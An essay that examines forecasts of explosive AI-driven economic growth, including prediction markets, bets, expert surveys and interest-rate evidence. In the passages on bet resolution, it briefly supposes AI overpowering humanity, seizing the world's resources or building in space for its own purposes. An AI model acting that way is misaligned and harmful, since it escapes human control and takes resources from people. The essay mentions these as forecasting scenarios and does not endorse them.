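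Another weakness is that the 58% is for "human-level" AI, and the AGI date may describe something less capable. According to Longterm Wiki, the system has to pass the long Turing test, score well on two benchmarks of knowledge and coding, and assemble a model Ferrari or do something equivalent. That takes more physical skill than a chatbot has, but far less than running a factory. In April 2026, seven traders in Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that the market's creator would not consider the system that meets the criteria to be AGI.

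Metaculus has a separate question on transformative AI, which Longterm Wiki describes as AI that can compress decades of progress into years. In February 2026, the median forecast for its arrival was May 2040. If the 58% applies to this kind of AI, and the growth again follows 3.4 years later, the chance of a year of 30% growth reaches only 29% by late 2043, compared with 46% by the start of 2043 using the AGI dates.

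### Can 58% fit with single-digit growth?

A 58% chance of a year with 30% growth is compatible with a median forecast of 9% growth five years after AGI, because growth has another ten years to speed up. In October 2024, forecasters gave a 25% chance that growth at the five-year mark would be above 20.4%, so the chance of 30% growth at that point was lower still. At least 33 of the 58 percentage points must therefore come from scenarios where growth reaches 30% in some other year, probably a later one.

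For growth to rise from the median forecast of 9.3% in the fifth year after AGI to 30% in the fifteenth, the growth rate would have to double about every six years. Under Roodman's equation, which is fitted to historical growth, the same rise would take nearly 14 years, so growth would reach 30% almost four years late. An economy that can build its own workers might well accelerate faster than that. The median forecast for the fifth year has since dropped to 7.4%, so the growth rate would now have to double every five years.

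The 7.4% is harder to reconcile with the question about 25% growth. A median gap of 3.35 years implies an even chance of a year with 25% growth before the five-year mark. But in July 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave only a 25% chance that growth at the five-year mark would exceed 11.6%. If both forecasts are right, in at least a quarter of cases growth reaches 25% and falls back below 11.6% by then. AI could cause such a short boom by quickly automating a fixed share of tasks and then stalling, but it seems unlikely that so many forecasters had this in mind.

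These forecasts may be consistent, because "average annual GDP growth" might mean the average over all five years. Four years at 3% and one at 25% average 7.1%, so a median of 7.4% would then be compatible with an even chance of a 25% year. Forecasters may also have answered the question about the gap assuming that 25% growth happens eventually, which would make the unconditional chance lower.

Some of the answers are probably careless. The early 2025 version of Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* (2021) had a 4.9% chance that 25% growth would come more than fifty years before AGI. Growth has not reached 25% yet, so for that to happen AGI would have to arrive after 2075. The median estimate of growth five years after AGI rose from 6.0% in June 2026 to 7.4% a month later. With 35 forecasters, a few revisions can move the median that far.

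### Different odds for the same event

The forecast for the century's highest annual growth rate conflicts with an earlier forecast on the same site, however the wording is read. In August 2026, its upper quartile was 28.9%, which puts the chance of a year with 30% growth before 2101 below 25%. Six months earlier, forecasters on the site had given a 50% chance of such a year by October 2059.

The upper quartile is also fragile. In February 2025 it was 76.1% in Metaculus' *What will the maximum world real GDP growth in percentage points be* (2020). By August 2026 only six more forecasters had joined and the median had hardly moved, but the chance of a year with 30% growth had fallen from above 25% to below it. Anyone using this question to estimate the chance of very high growth is relying on perhaps a dozen people.

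A third Metaculus question concerns a bet by the economist Bryan Caplan that no year of 30% growth will occur by January 2043. In autumn 2025, 43 forecasters in Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* (2024) gave him an 85% chance of winning, which leaves 15% for explosive growth. On the Metaculus question about the first year of 30% growth, the probability was already 25% by the end of 2035. Manifold's probability of such a year by January 2043 was 45%, three times the 15% from the Caplan question. The close match between Manifold and the implied curve may therefore depend heavily on which Metaculus question is used in the calculation.

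Manifold's prices have also contradicted one another. In July 2025, a Manifold market gave a 28% chance of growth above 21% in some year this century. That should have been at least as high as the 45% for a year of 30% growth before 2043, since any such year would also be above 21%. By February 2026 the 28% had risen to 58%, which removes the contradiction but shows that the earlier price was unreliable.

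The odds on more extreme growth are even stranger. In April 2025, 14 traders in Manifold's market *Will the world economy grow by more than 10000%* gave a 14% chance that output would multiply about a hundredfold in one year before 2035. A year of 30% growth had a 25% chance. Together, these odds imply that explosive growth, if it came by then, would more likely than not include a year of hundredfold growth. For the 2027 deadline, both events had a 3% chance.

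### Why traders leave the prices alone

In a busy market for real money, traders would profit from such mistakes and correct them in the process. Here it is barely worth the effort. At the July 2025 prices, a trader could pay 28 for Yes on 21% growth this century and 55 for No on 30% growth before 2043. At least one of the bets has to pay 100 by 2043, so the trader is certain to make at least 17 on an outlay of 83, but that is a guaranteed return of only 1.1% a year, in play money. Even a trader who was sure that growth would not reach 30% before 2043 could earn only 3.5% a year by betting on No at 55. The same play money could earn more in a market that ends next month.

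This keeps the price too high if the sceptics are right. Other incentives push it down. Someone who expects AI to cause explosive growth by taking control of the economy has no reason to buy Yes, because there may be no one left to pay out, or nothing to spend the winnings on. Metaculus points have the same drawback. Its forecasters put the chance of human extinction within five years of AGI at 1%, but if extinction happened, nobody could collect points for having said 50%. Even if people do well out of explosive growth, a fixed payout is worth much less to a winner who has become many times richer.

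Because these effects pull in opposite directions, there is no simple correction to apply to the price.

The waiting problem is less serious on Metaculus, where a forecast ties up no money. But the conditional question is not due to be settled until 2100, so few forecasters can expect to see their score. They have little reason to update their answers or check them against the site's other questions.

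### Bets for real money

The bet described in Caplan's *Explosive Growth Bet* avoids some of these problems. Caplan pays Matthew Barnett, who also wrote several of the Metaculus questions, $2,000 if GWP exceeds its previous peak by 30% in any year by January 2043. Otherwise Barnett pays Caplan $500. They measure both sums in S&P 500 shares at the July 27, 2023 price, because Caplan thought $2,000 would be trivial in a world where he had lost. The shares can also grow in value, which makes up for the wait.

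A much larger bet followed in August 2026. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others stake $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if American GDP per person in any quarter through the end of 2033 is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. The stakes rise with consumer prices. Neither side has to deposit its stake, so both can invest the money until the bet ends, but the winners have to trust the losers to pay.

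Both bets are at four to one, which implies a 20% chance, but this is not a market price. Presumably Barnett thinks his chance of winning is above 20% and Caplan thinks it is below, but the odds don't show how far each estimate is from 20%. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), a post on an economics blog, calls the disagreement "genuine and important" and sides with Moll.

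Still, the August bet makes Manifold's 25% look high. It would be very hard for the world to grow by 30% in a year without growth of 15% per person in the United States, so the Manifold event is much less likely than the one in the bet. Manifold's deadline is only a year later. Someone who believed the 25% should have been eager to take MacAskill's side against Moll and Ho, because the terms would have been very favorable.

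Someone who bets that the world will end has to be paid in advance, because they could not collect afterward. Caplan (2017) made such a bet with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, paying him $100 upfront. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by January 1, 2030. The bet works like a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation that is canceled if the world ends. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan reports that he also paid Greg Colburn $250 on the same terms. The method could work for explosive growth as well, but it relies on the person paid in advance still being able to pay years later.

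### Who decides what output was?

Most of these questions are settled by official statistics, but an economy growing by 30% a year might be very hard to measure. Manifold's main sources are the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the United Nations, and its rules also allow figures from other credible institutions and let the market's creator exclude any that seem unreliable. Barnett, who created the markets, has a bet with Caplan on the same event as the 2043 market, so traders have to guess how he would settle a dispute in which he has money at stake.

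MacAskill and Moll were more careful. They named one American data series, specified that only humans count toward the population, and left disputes to a neutral arbiter. Their rules prevent a quarrel, but a boom that statisticians missed would not count.

An earlier bet between Barnett and Ted Sanders, which Caplan quotes, can also be won if world energy consumption rises 30% above its previous peak in a year. *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* explains the reason for asking about energy. AI might overpower humanity and take the world's resources for its own goals, in which case measured GDP could collapse while industrial activity soared. An energy test would detect that activity but miss a boom that came from using energy more efficiently.

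In the bet described in Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wins $5,000 if GWP reaches four times its 2024 level, or falls to half of it, in any year by the end of 2044. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky has to accept Caplan as the judge, but the test is what output "conceptually" was, even if the official figures differ, and Caplan has promised to count things like AI systems building in space for their own purposes. This would cover much of Korinek's case, in which the AI economy booms while the human one stagnates.

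### How well the platforms do on shorter questions

The crowd could still be well informed despite these problems, and its short-term record can be checked. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports a Metaculus comparison in which professional forecasters beat AI systems, which came close to the accuracy of the site's community forecast. So the community's record is respectable, though below that of the best people. AI has since improved, and Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat top human performance on traditional questions. He lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges, and the 58% is a conditional forecast. He also complains that Metaculus and prediction markets cover few questions and that their rules for settling them often trip people up.

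The Metaculus community's forecasts for the arrival of AI have missed in both directions. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported in 2023 that forecasters expected a weaker form of general AI in January 2026, down from October 2042 a year earlier. By July 2026, the forecast was September 2027. The 2023 forecast was therefore too early, but the 2022 forecast now looks too late by a much wider margin. The rules may explain part of the delay, since they require one system to do several set tasks, including exploring all 24 rooms of an old video game. Developers may have no reason to try.

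There is much less evidence for judging forecasts of growth. Manifold gives a 3% chance of a year with 30% growth before 2027. That question will almost certainly resolve No, but this is a weak test because No would be likely whether the right probability was 3% or 0.01%. *What will the world real GDP growth rate be in 2030?* (Barnett, 2020) will be a better test. Its median forecast on Metaculus rose from 3.8% in November 2025 to 4.4% by June 2026, with a 25% chance of growth above 6.0%. Only 36 people had answered, but the result should be known in about four years.

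## Surveys of economists, AI experts and superforecasters

Researchers have also paid selected economists, AI experts and superforecasters to answer questions about growth. Even assuming that advanced AI arrives by 2030, these groups expect much less growth from it than the crowds do on Metaculus and Manifold, where anyone can answer.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed of these surveys. The median economist surveyed expects the American economy to grow 2.5% a year in the late 2040s. This forecast rises only to 3.5% if AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

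### Who answered

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and about 3% completed it. After checking qualifications, they kept 69 economists and 52 "AI experts", of whom 27 came from AI companies and 25 were researchers on AI policy. Thirty-eight superforecasters and 401 members of the American public also took part. The questions took eight hours on average. Experts earned $100 an hour and superforecasters $60. Extra prizes went to the people who explained their forecasts best, since nobody will know for decades whose forecasts were right.

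With so few replies, it matters who chose to answer. The economists who replied were younger, less widely published and more often European than those invited. Karger and colleagues gave more weight to the under-represented groups, which hardly changed the results. But weighting by age or continent can't correct for differences in opinion between those who replied and those who didn't. Economists who think talk of advanced AI is silly, or who are busy building it, may not want to spend eight hours on a survey about it. Only two of the 69 economists came from the pool of well-known economists, which included Nobel Prize winners.

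### Three versions of 2030

Everyone gave a probability for each of three scenarios describing what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030.

| Scenario | Research and office work | Robots and vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI reviews scientific literature like a capable PhD student and handles half of the freelance coding jobs that take a person a day | Robots unload dishwashers in some homes |
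| Moderate | Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells, and AI handles almost all freelance coding jobs that take five days | Robots wash dishes as fast as people, and robotaxis drive anywhere people can |
| Rapid | AI researchers finish years of work in months or days, and AI surpasses all freelance programmers, paralegals and clerical workers | Robots can help in any home or factory in the world |

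An ability counts only if AI can do the task as cheaply and reliably as a person. The scenarios don't specify how widely AI is used, because laws or habits could delay adoption. As described, AI in the rapid scenario is close to Davidson's virtual worker, and it already has the robots that the virtual worker would still need to develop.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. AI experts gave almost the same answers, with 16% for the rapid scenario. Superforecasters gave it 13%.

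### The growth forecasts

The growth questions are about the average annual US growth rate over five years. In the table, "overall" means an unconditional forecast, and each figure is the median answer in its group. The ranges run from the median 10th percentile to the median 90th. A respondent's 10th percentile is the rate they think growth has a 10% chance of falling below.

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid |
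|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% (1.0–7.0%) |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% (2.3–9.3%) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% (1.0–7.0%) |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% (2.5–7.1%) |

These forecasts are optimistic by the usual standards. Karger and colleagues compared the economists' 2.5% for 2025–2029 with nine forecasts from government agencies, banks and other institutions, and eight of the nine were between 1.9% and 2.1%. Growth of 3.5% in the late 2040s would leave the economy about 25% larger in 2050 than the economists' overall forecast implies. But the United States grew even faster from 1951 to 1973, by about 4.1% a year.

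Neither period is ideal for testing what advanced AI would do. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the earlier period ends in 2029, so the 3.3% is a forecast of growth while such AI is still being developed, before its economic effects could build up.

The later period leaves plenty of time, but the scenarios don't specify what happens to AI after 2030, so slow progress until then doesn't rule out very advanced AI by 2040. The economists' 2.0% for the late 2040s in the slow scenario is therefore not a forecast for a world without such AI. If they expect it to arrive in the 2030s, the gap between 2.0% and 3.5% reflects only the effect of getting it earlier.

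### How much the timeline matters

For 2025–2029, the economists' median forecasts are 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. Weighting these by the probabilities gives

0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.6% + 0.140 × 3.3% = 2.47%,

which matches their overall forecast of 2.5%. Karger and colleagues had asked people to revise answers that contradicted one another, so some agreement is to be expected. Still, the sum shows that the economists did not simply forget about AI when they gave their overall forecast. They included a 14% chance of the rapid scenario, and it made little difference.

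A shorter timeline would not make much difference either. Raising the probability of the rapid scenario to 50%, and reducing the other two in proportion, lifts the growth forecast for 2025–2029 only to 2.8%, and raising it to 100% lifts the forecast only to 3.3%. In Davidson's tree, by contrast, each ten-percentage-point increase in the chance of a virtual worker raises the chance of explosive growth by 5.8 points.

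A shorter version of the survey provides some direct evidence for this. In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute gave it to a separate panel of experts that it questions regularly. The median economist on that panel gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, twice the 10% in the main survey. Yet the panel's economists forecast growth for the late 2040s of 3.0% overall and 4.0% under rapid progress, each only half a percentage point higher than in the main survey.

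In the AI experts' forecasts for the late 2040s, the scenario medians of 2.6%, 4.0% and 5.3% have a weighted average of 3.7%, but the overall median is 3.0%. The two can differ because medians, unlike averages, don't have to add up. For example, someone who gives an 84% chance of 3% growth and a 16% chance of 10% growth has a median of 3% and an average of 4.1%. A person can therefore give an overall median close to today's growth rate and still see a real chance of much faster growth.

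### Why economists expect so little

The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the paper, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, gives the economists' written reasons. Many expect slow and uneven adoption. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity noticeably. Power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build. An ageing population, lower immigration and trade wars could offset part of the gain. Several economists pointed out that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth. Others thought AI might hurt GDP if it caused unrest or led many people to stop working.

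The 20% of respondents with the highest forecasts for 2030 expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh all this. Some also doubted that American GDP would remain a useful measure, since it is unclear whether it would include economic activity in space or whether the United States would still exist.

Slow adoption is a good reason to expect little extra growth before 2030, but a less convincing one for the late 2040s, when AI as cheap and reliable as a person would have been available for at least fifteen years. In the rapid scenario, the economists expect the share of American adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and generative AI to assist with 62% of working hours. So they imagine that AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, yet twenty years later most of today's workforce still has jobs and does more than a third of its work without AI. Laws and professional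 resistance could bring this about, as Jones argues, but it is also possible that many economists did not take the scenario literally.

### From three percentiles to a distribution

Medians don't show how likely each group thinks very fast growth is. To estimate this, Karger and colleagues asked for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of growth, both overall and in the rapid scenario. They then fitted a normal distribution (a symmetrical bell curve) to each person's three answers.

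A normal distribution is defined by its mean and standard deviation, and its 10th and 90th percentiles lie 1.28 standard deviations either side of the mean. In the rapid scenario, the economists' median answers for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of growth in the late 2040s are 1.0%, 3.5% and 7.0%. A normal distribution that matches the lowest and highest answers has a mean of 4.0% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Its 50th percentile is also 4.0%, half a point above the economists' answer, because a normal distribution is symmetrical and their answers are skewed towards high growth.

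Averaging everyone's curves gives a mixture distribution for the whole group. The economists' mixture puts the chance of growth above 10% at 5.0%, compared with about 0.5% for the curve just described. Nearly all of that 5.0% comes from a minority whose forecasts are much higher than the median economist's, and a group median would discard their views.

| Group | Chance of average growth above 10% in 2045–2049, overall | The same, rapid scenario |
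|---|---|---|
| Economists | 0.9% | 5.0% |
| AI experts | 1.4% | 10.4% |
| Superforecasters | 0.4% | 5.6% |
| General public | 0.8% | 7.4% |

The AI experts' 10.4% looks slightly too low. A quarter of them gave a median growth forecast of at least 10% for the rapid scenario, which means each of them saw at least a 50% chance of growth that high. Even if all the other experts saw no chance of it, the group's average would be at least 12.5%. The gap may arise because the fitted curves do not reproduce the experts' answers exactly.

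The table is not enough to estimate the odds of explosive growth, because three percentiles give very little information about an outcome as extreme as 30% growth. Growth is also averaged over five years, so a single year at 30% would not raise the average above 10%.

### Splitting the disagreement

Economists' growth forecasts might differ because they disagree about how fast AI will improve or about what it would do to the economy. Karger and colleagues measured how much each disagreement contributes to the differences.

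They began by merging the slow and moderate scenarios, because they had asked for 10th and 90th percentiles only overall and in the rapid scenario. If a person gives the rapid scenario a probability p, expects average growth of m overall and expects m_R in the rapid scenario, then the average in the merged scenario has to be

(m − p·m_R) / (1 − p).

With p at 14%, m at 2.5% and m_R at 3.3%, this comes to 2.4%. Similar reasoning gives the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, but the result is sometimes impossible. Suppose someone gives the rapid scenario a 50% chance, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, but gives overall growth a standard deviation of only 1 point. The rapid scenario alone would contribute 0.5 × 2.5², or about 3.1, to the overall variance, which is only 1. Karger and colleagues dropped such answers, which removed about a fifth of the economists on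 some questions.

An invented example with two forecasters, Ann and Ben, shows how the split works.

| | Chance of rapid progress | Average growth if rapid | Average growth otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 40% | 7% | 2% |
| Ben | 20% | 4% | 2% |

Both have a standard deviation of one point in either scenario. To combine their views, pick Ann or Ben at random, then pick a scenario using that person's probabilities, then draw a growth rate from that person's curve. The variance of the result has four parts:

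1. **Doubt about growth within a scenario.** Ann and Ben each have a variance of 1 in either scenario, so this part is 1.
2. **Disagreement about growth within a scenario.** Ann gives rapid progress twice the probability that Ben does, so two-thirds of the rapid draws come from her. Their average is 6%. Ann's forecast is 1 point above this and Ben's is 2 points below, which gives a variance of ⅔ × 1² + ⅓ × 2² = 2. Rapid progress has an average probability of 30%, so this part is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. They agree about growth in the other scenario, which adds nothing.
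3. **Doubt about which scenario will happen.** Average growth is 6% in the rapid scenario and 2% otherwise, a gap of 4 points. Ann's doubt contributes 0.4 × 0.6 × 4² = 3.84 and Ben's contributes 0.2 × 0.8 × 4² = 2.56. The average is 3.2.
4. **Disagreement about which scenario will happen.** Ann and Ben are each 10 points away from their average probability of 30%. This part is 0.1² × 4² = 0.16.

The total is 4.96. The table compares the shares with those in the economists' forecasts.

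| Part of the variance | Ann and Ben | Economists, 2025–2029 | Economists, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt about growth within a scenario | 20% | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 12% | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Doubt about which scenario will happen | 65% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the variance comes from economists' own uncertainty. The variance due to disagreement comes almost entirely from differing views on the economic effects of AI. Disagreement about AI progress accounts for only 0.3% of the variance in the growth forecasts for 2025–2029.

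This number is so small because the economists expect similar growth in each scenario. As the last part showed, disagreement about AI progress contributes the variance of people's probabilities multiplied by the square of the growth gap between the scenarios, and the published shares imply a gap of only about one percentage point. Even if half of the economists were certain of rapid progress and the other half were certain it would not happen, their disagreement about it would account for only about 8% of the variance. If they all thought that rapid progress meant 30% growth, their different probabilities for it would cause nearly all of their disagreement about growth. The result therefore applies only to people who expect advanced AI to have a modest effect.

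Merging the slow and moderate scenarios also hides some disagreement about AI, though not much. The middle half of the economists' probabilities for the slow scenario runs from 17% to 60%, which implies a standard deviation of about 32 percentage points if the probabilities follow a bell curve. Growth differs by 0.6 percentage points between the two scenarios, so this disagreement contributes roughly 0.32² × 0.6², or 0.04, which is under 2% of the total variance of 2.23.

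### Is the disagreement about AI or about economics?

Cunningham had concluded the opposite: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He thinks forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve, and much less about how quickly companies will adopt it or how well it can replace human work.

The fourteen published forecasts he collected fit this view. The low forecasts from researchers at the International Monetary Fund and the Penn Wharton Budget Model share Acemoglu's assumption about how few exposed tasks companies will automate. Goldman Sachs's forecast, in the middle of the range, excludes outdoor and physical work. The two highest forecasts, from GATE and from Korinek and Suh, allow AI to take over every task. GATE would presumably also produce low growth if it used the low forecasters' assumptions about AI.

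Models that make different assumptions about AI can't show whether the people who built them would agree about the same AI. Giving all forecasters the same scenarios tests this, and they still disagree. Economists and AI experts assign almost the same probability to rapid AI progress, but if it happens, economists forecast growth of 3.5% and AI experts forecast 5.3%. Forecasts differ even more within each group. The middle half of the AI experts' median growth forecasts for that scenario ranges from 3.1% to 10.0%.

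Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the scenarios are vague, which could make disagreement about AI look like disagreement about economics. Each scenario combines office work, science and robotics, so two respondents may imagine different capabilities. The rapid scenario also has no upper limit, so one respondent may imagine AI that barely qualifies while another imagines AI far beyond that. They think the vagueness had a limited effect, because respondents' written reasons show that those who departed from the scenario mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

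That reply is only partly reassuring. Robotics may matter more for growth than anything else in the scenario, because physical work is the most obvious bottleneck once AI can do office work. If many respondents assumed worse robots, their forecasts are not for the AI that the scenario describes. For the late 2040s, even people who agree about AI in 2030 may disagree about how it will develop over the following fifteen years. The split counts these differences in assumptions about robots and later AI as disagreement about economics.

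Karger and colleagues also suspect that people stayed too close to the historical data, which the survey website displayed prominently. This could have pulled the growth forecasts towards 2–3%. It can't be the whole explanation, because the same economists forecast a labour force participation rate of 55%, far below anything in recent decades. The sample may also leave out people with the most extreme expectations of AI, such as some heads of AI companies. Cunningham could be right about the dispute between those people and economists, even though he is wrong about disputes among economists.

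### A wider panel in mid-2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* includes growth forecasts for countries beyond the United States. It covers a round of questions the Institute asked its regular panel between June 16 and July 7, 2026.

If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow 5% in 2050, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades, and sees a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10%. In February, the panel's median forecast for American growth in the late 2040s was also 5.0% under rapid progress, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 8.6%. The two rounds covered different groups of countries, but the forecasts show no sign of a large change in opinion.

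The panel expects AI to boost growth less in developing economies. These economies grew 4.4% in 2025, and the median forecast for 2050 under rapid progress is close to 6%, about their average in the 2000s. Some respondents argued that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries, so workers in poor countries could no longer move from low-productivity jobs into factories. The panel is closer here to Jones than to Davidson, who thought AI might help poor countries catch up quickly. If developing countries grow this slowly, a global explosion is also less likely, because rich countries would have to grow by much more than 30% to make up for it.

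If both medians are right, the world economy would grow by 5–6% in 2050, about twice the recent rate. In February the panel's median expert gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance. With a one-in-ten chance of double-digit growth in advanced economies in that scenario, this adds two percentage points to the overall odds of such growth in 2050. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a year of 30% growth within 15 years of human-level AI at 58%. Such a year is more likely to occur in a 15-year period than in 2050 alone, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

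### The 2022 tournament

Most of these surveys collected forecasts of growth rates, from which the odds of an extreme year have to be inferred. The Forecasting Research Institute collected such odds directly in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, worked in teams and tried to persuade one another. One question was whether world GDP, adjusted for inflation, would exceed its previous peak by more than 15% in any year by 2100. That is half the usual 30% threshold for explosive growth, so the answers should be upper limits on the odds of a 30% year.

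The median superforecaster said 2.75% and the median expert said 19%, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the results with the Institute. Few people answered this question, so a useful check on these figures is a follow-up survey, which most participants completed between November 2022 and February 2023.

| Follow-up question | Superforecasters (78) | All experts (58–59) | AI experts (23) |
|---|---|---|---|
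| World growth above 15% in some year by 2100 | 3% | 10% | 5% |
| "Transformative AI" by 2070 | 3.8% | 16% | 15% |
| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 25% | 20% |

The first two rows contradict each other. The survey defined transformative AI as a year in which world GDP exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%, which is the event in the first row. An event can't be more likely by 2070 than by 2100, but the median probability for 2070 was higher in all three groups, and three times as high among AI experts. Respondents may have answered based on the name and paid little attention to the definition. The wording changed the experts' answers by as much as those answers differed from the superforecasters'.

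The AI experts' answers also depend on very few people. Only five of those who took the follow-up survey had answered the growth question during the tournament, and their median was 25%, compared with a median of 5% among 23 people.

The superforecasters' answers are steadier, and they show that an AI timeline may be a poor guide to growth. In the tournament, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom was to judge whether AGI existed, their median chance of AGI by 2100 was 75%. If 15% growth required such AI, the medians would imply that AGI had less than a 4% chance of causing it by 2100. The follow-up survey defined AGI more strictly, as AI that can cheaply and fully replace human labour or that changes the world just as profoundly. Dividing the superforecasters' 3.8% for transformative AI by their 13% for AGI gives a conditional probability of 29%. The same calculation for the experts as a whole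 gives 64%, close to Davidson's 60% for a much more demanding kind of growth. Dividing one median by another is a rough method, but the stricter definition clearly brings the groups nearer to the growth models.

Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters did better at this mainly because they were better at predicting one another. They are a small community that often discusses forecasts, so their high scores are weak evidence that they know more about long-run growth.

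### How the tournament's forecasters have done since

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, including four about tests of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probability each group had given to what happened.

| Test | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
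| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so, which is a good reason to think their AGI dates were too late. But they may not have underestimated AGI's effect on the economy. Explosive growth would require a great deal of building, and both groups were too optimistic about some technologies that require building expensive plants. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million.

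Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. As individuals, neither group beat the simple rules of assuming no change or continuing the current trend, although the median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. The Institute found no connection between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risks, so the track record doesn't show whether 2.75% or 19% is the better forecast for growth above 15%.

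It does suggest a partial correction. If the superforecasters should have given AGI a 60% chance by 2070 instead of 13%, and their conditional probability of 29% was right, their odds of 15% growth by then would rise from 3.8% to about 18%. Raising them much further would require a different view of how AGI affects growth, which none of the resolved questions tests. The next group of questions resolves in 2030 and includes labour force participation in rich countries and the share of American GDP from software and information services.

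## What interest rates imply about expected growth

Long-term interest rates may reveal how much growth investors expect, because expected growth should affect the return they ask for when they lend to governments for thirty years. These investors have trillions of dollars at stake, while survey respondents lose nothing if their growth forecasts are wrong.

Interest rates in spring 2026 were far too low to be consistent with a widespread belief that explosive growth would begin within ten years. They are much weaker evidence against explosive growth later in the century, and economists disagree about whether expecting powerful AI should raise rates at all.

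### Why people who expect to be rich save less

Someone who earns $50,000 this year and expects to earn $500,000 next year would get more use from an extra $1,000 now than later, so she has more reason to borrow than to save. If most people are in her position, more people want to borrow than lend, and the interest rate rises until enough of them are willing to postpone spending.

Economists express this in the Ramsey rule:

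r = ρ + θg

- r is the real interest rate, which is the rate after subtracting inflation.
- ρ is how impatient people are, including the chance that they will die before they can spend their savings.
- g is the growth rate of consumption per person.
- θ is how fast extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If θ is 1, someone twice as rich gets half as much from another dollar. If θ is 2, she gets a quarter as much.

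With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Economists usually put θ between 0.5 and 5, so 30% growth would imply an extraordinarily high real rate, anywhere from 16% to 151%.

Suppose that each year AI has a 10% chance of arriving and permanently raising growth from 2% to 30%. Average growth in the first year is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%. The rule gives a real rate of 5.8%, almost double the 3% without AI.

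### Why average growth is not enough

That 5.8% is slightly too high. Lenders care about how useful the repayment will be to them, and a dollar is most useful in the futures where they are poorest. The exact condition is

1 + r = (1 + ρ) / E[(1 + g)^(−θ)],

where E means the average over all possible futures. In the example, that average is 0.9/1.02 + 0.1/1.30 = 0.959, which gives a rate of 5.3%.

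The error grows with time. Over ten years, growth in the example averages 13.6% a year, so the simple rule gives a rate of 14.6%, while the exact calculation gives 9.9%. There is a 35% chance that the AI hasn't arrived after ten years, and about two-thirds of the bond's value comes from those futures, because people in them are still poor enough to need the money.

Uncertainty can even reverse the effect. If growth follows a lognormal distribution with variance v, the rule becomes

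r = ρ + θg − ½θ²v.

Suppose news about AI raises expected growth by one percentage point but also raises the standard deviation of growth from almost nothing to 20 points. With θ at 1, the higher expected growth adds one point to the interest rate, while the extra uncertainty subtracts two because people save more as a precaution. The rate falls by one point overall.

### The argument from low rates

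In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used the Ramsey rule to argue that investors did not expect transformative AI soon. People have little reason to save if they expect AI to make everyone rich soon, and no reason if they expect it to kill everyone soon, so either belief should push up long-term real rates.

Share prices are harder to interpret than interest rates. Hopes of profit from AI would raise them, and fears of extinction would lower them. Even the prospect of safe AI could lower them, because it would raise interest rates, and higher rates reduce what future profits are worth today.

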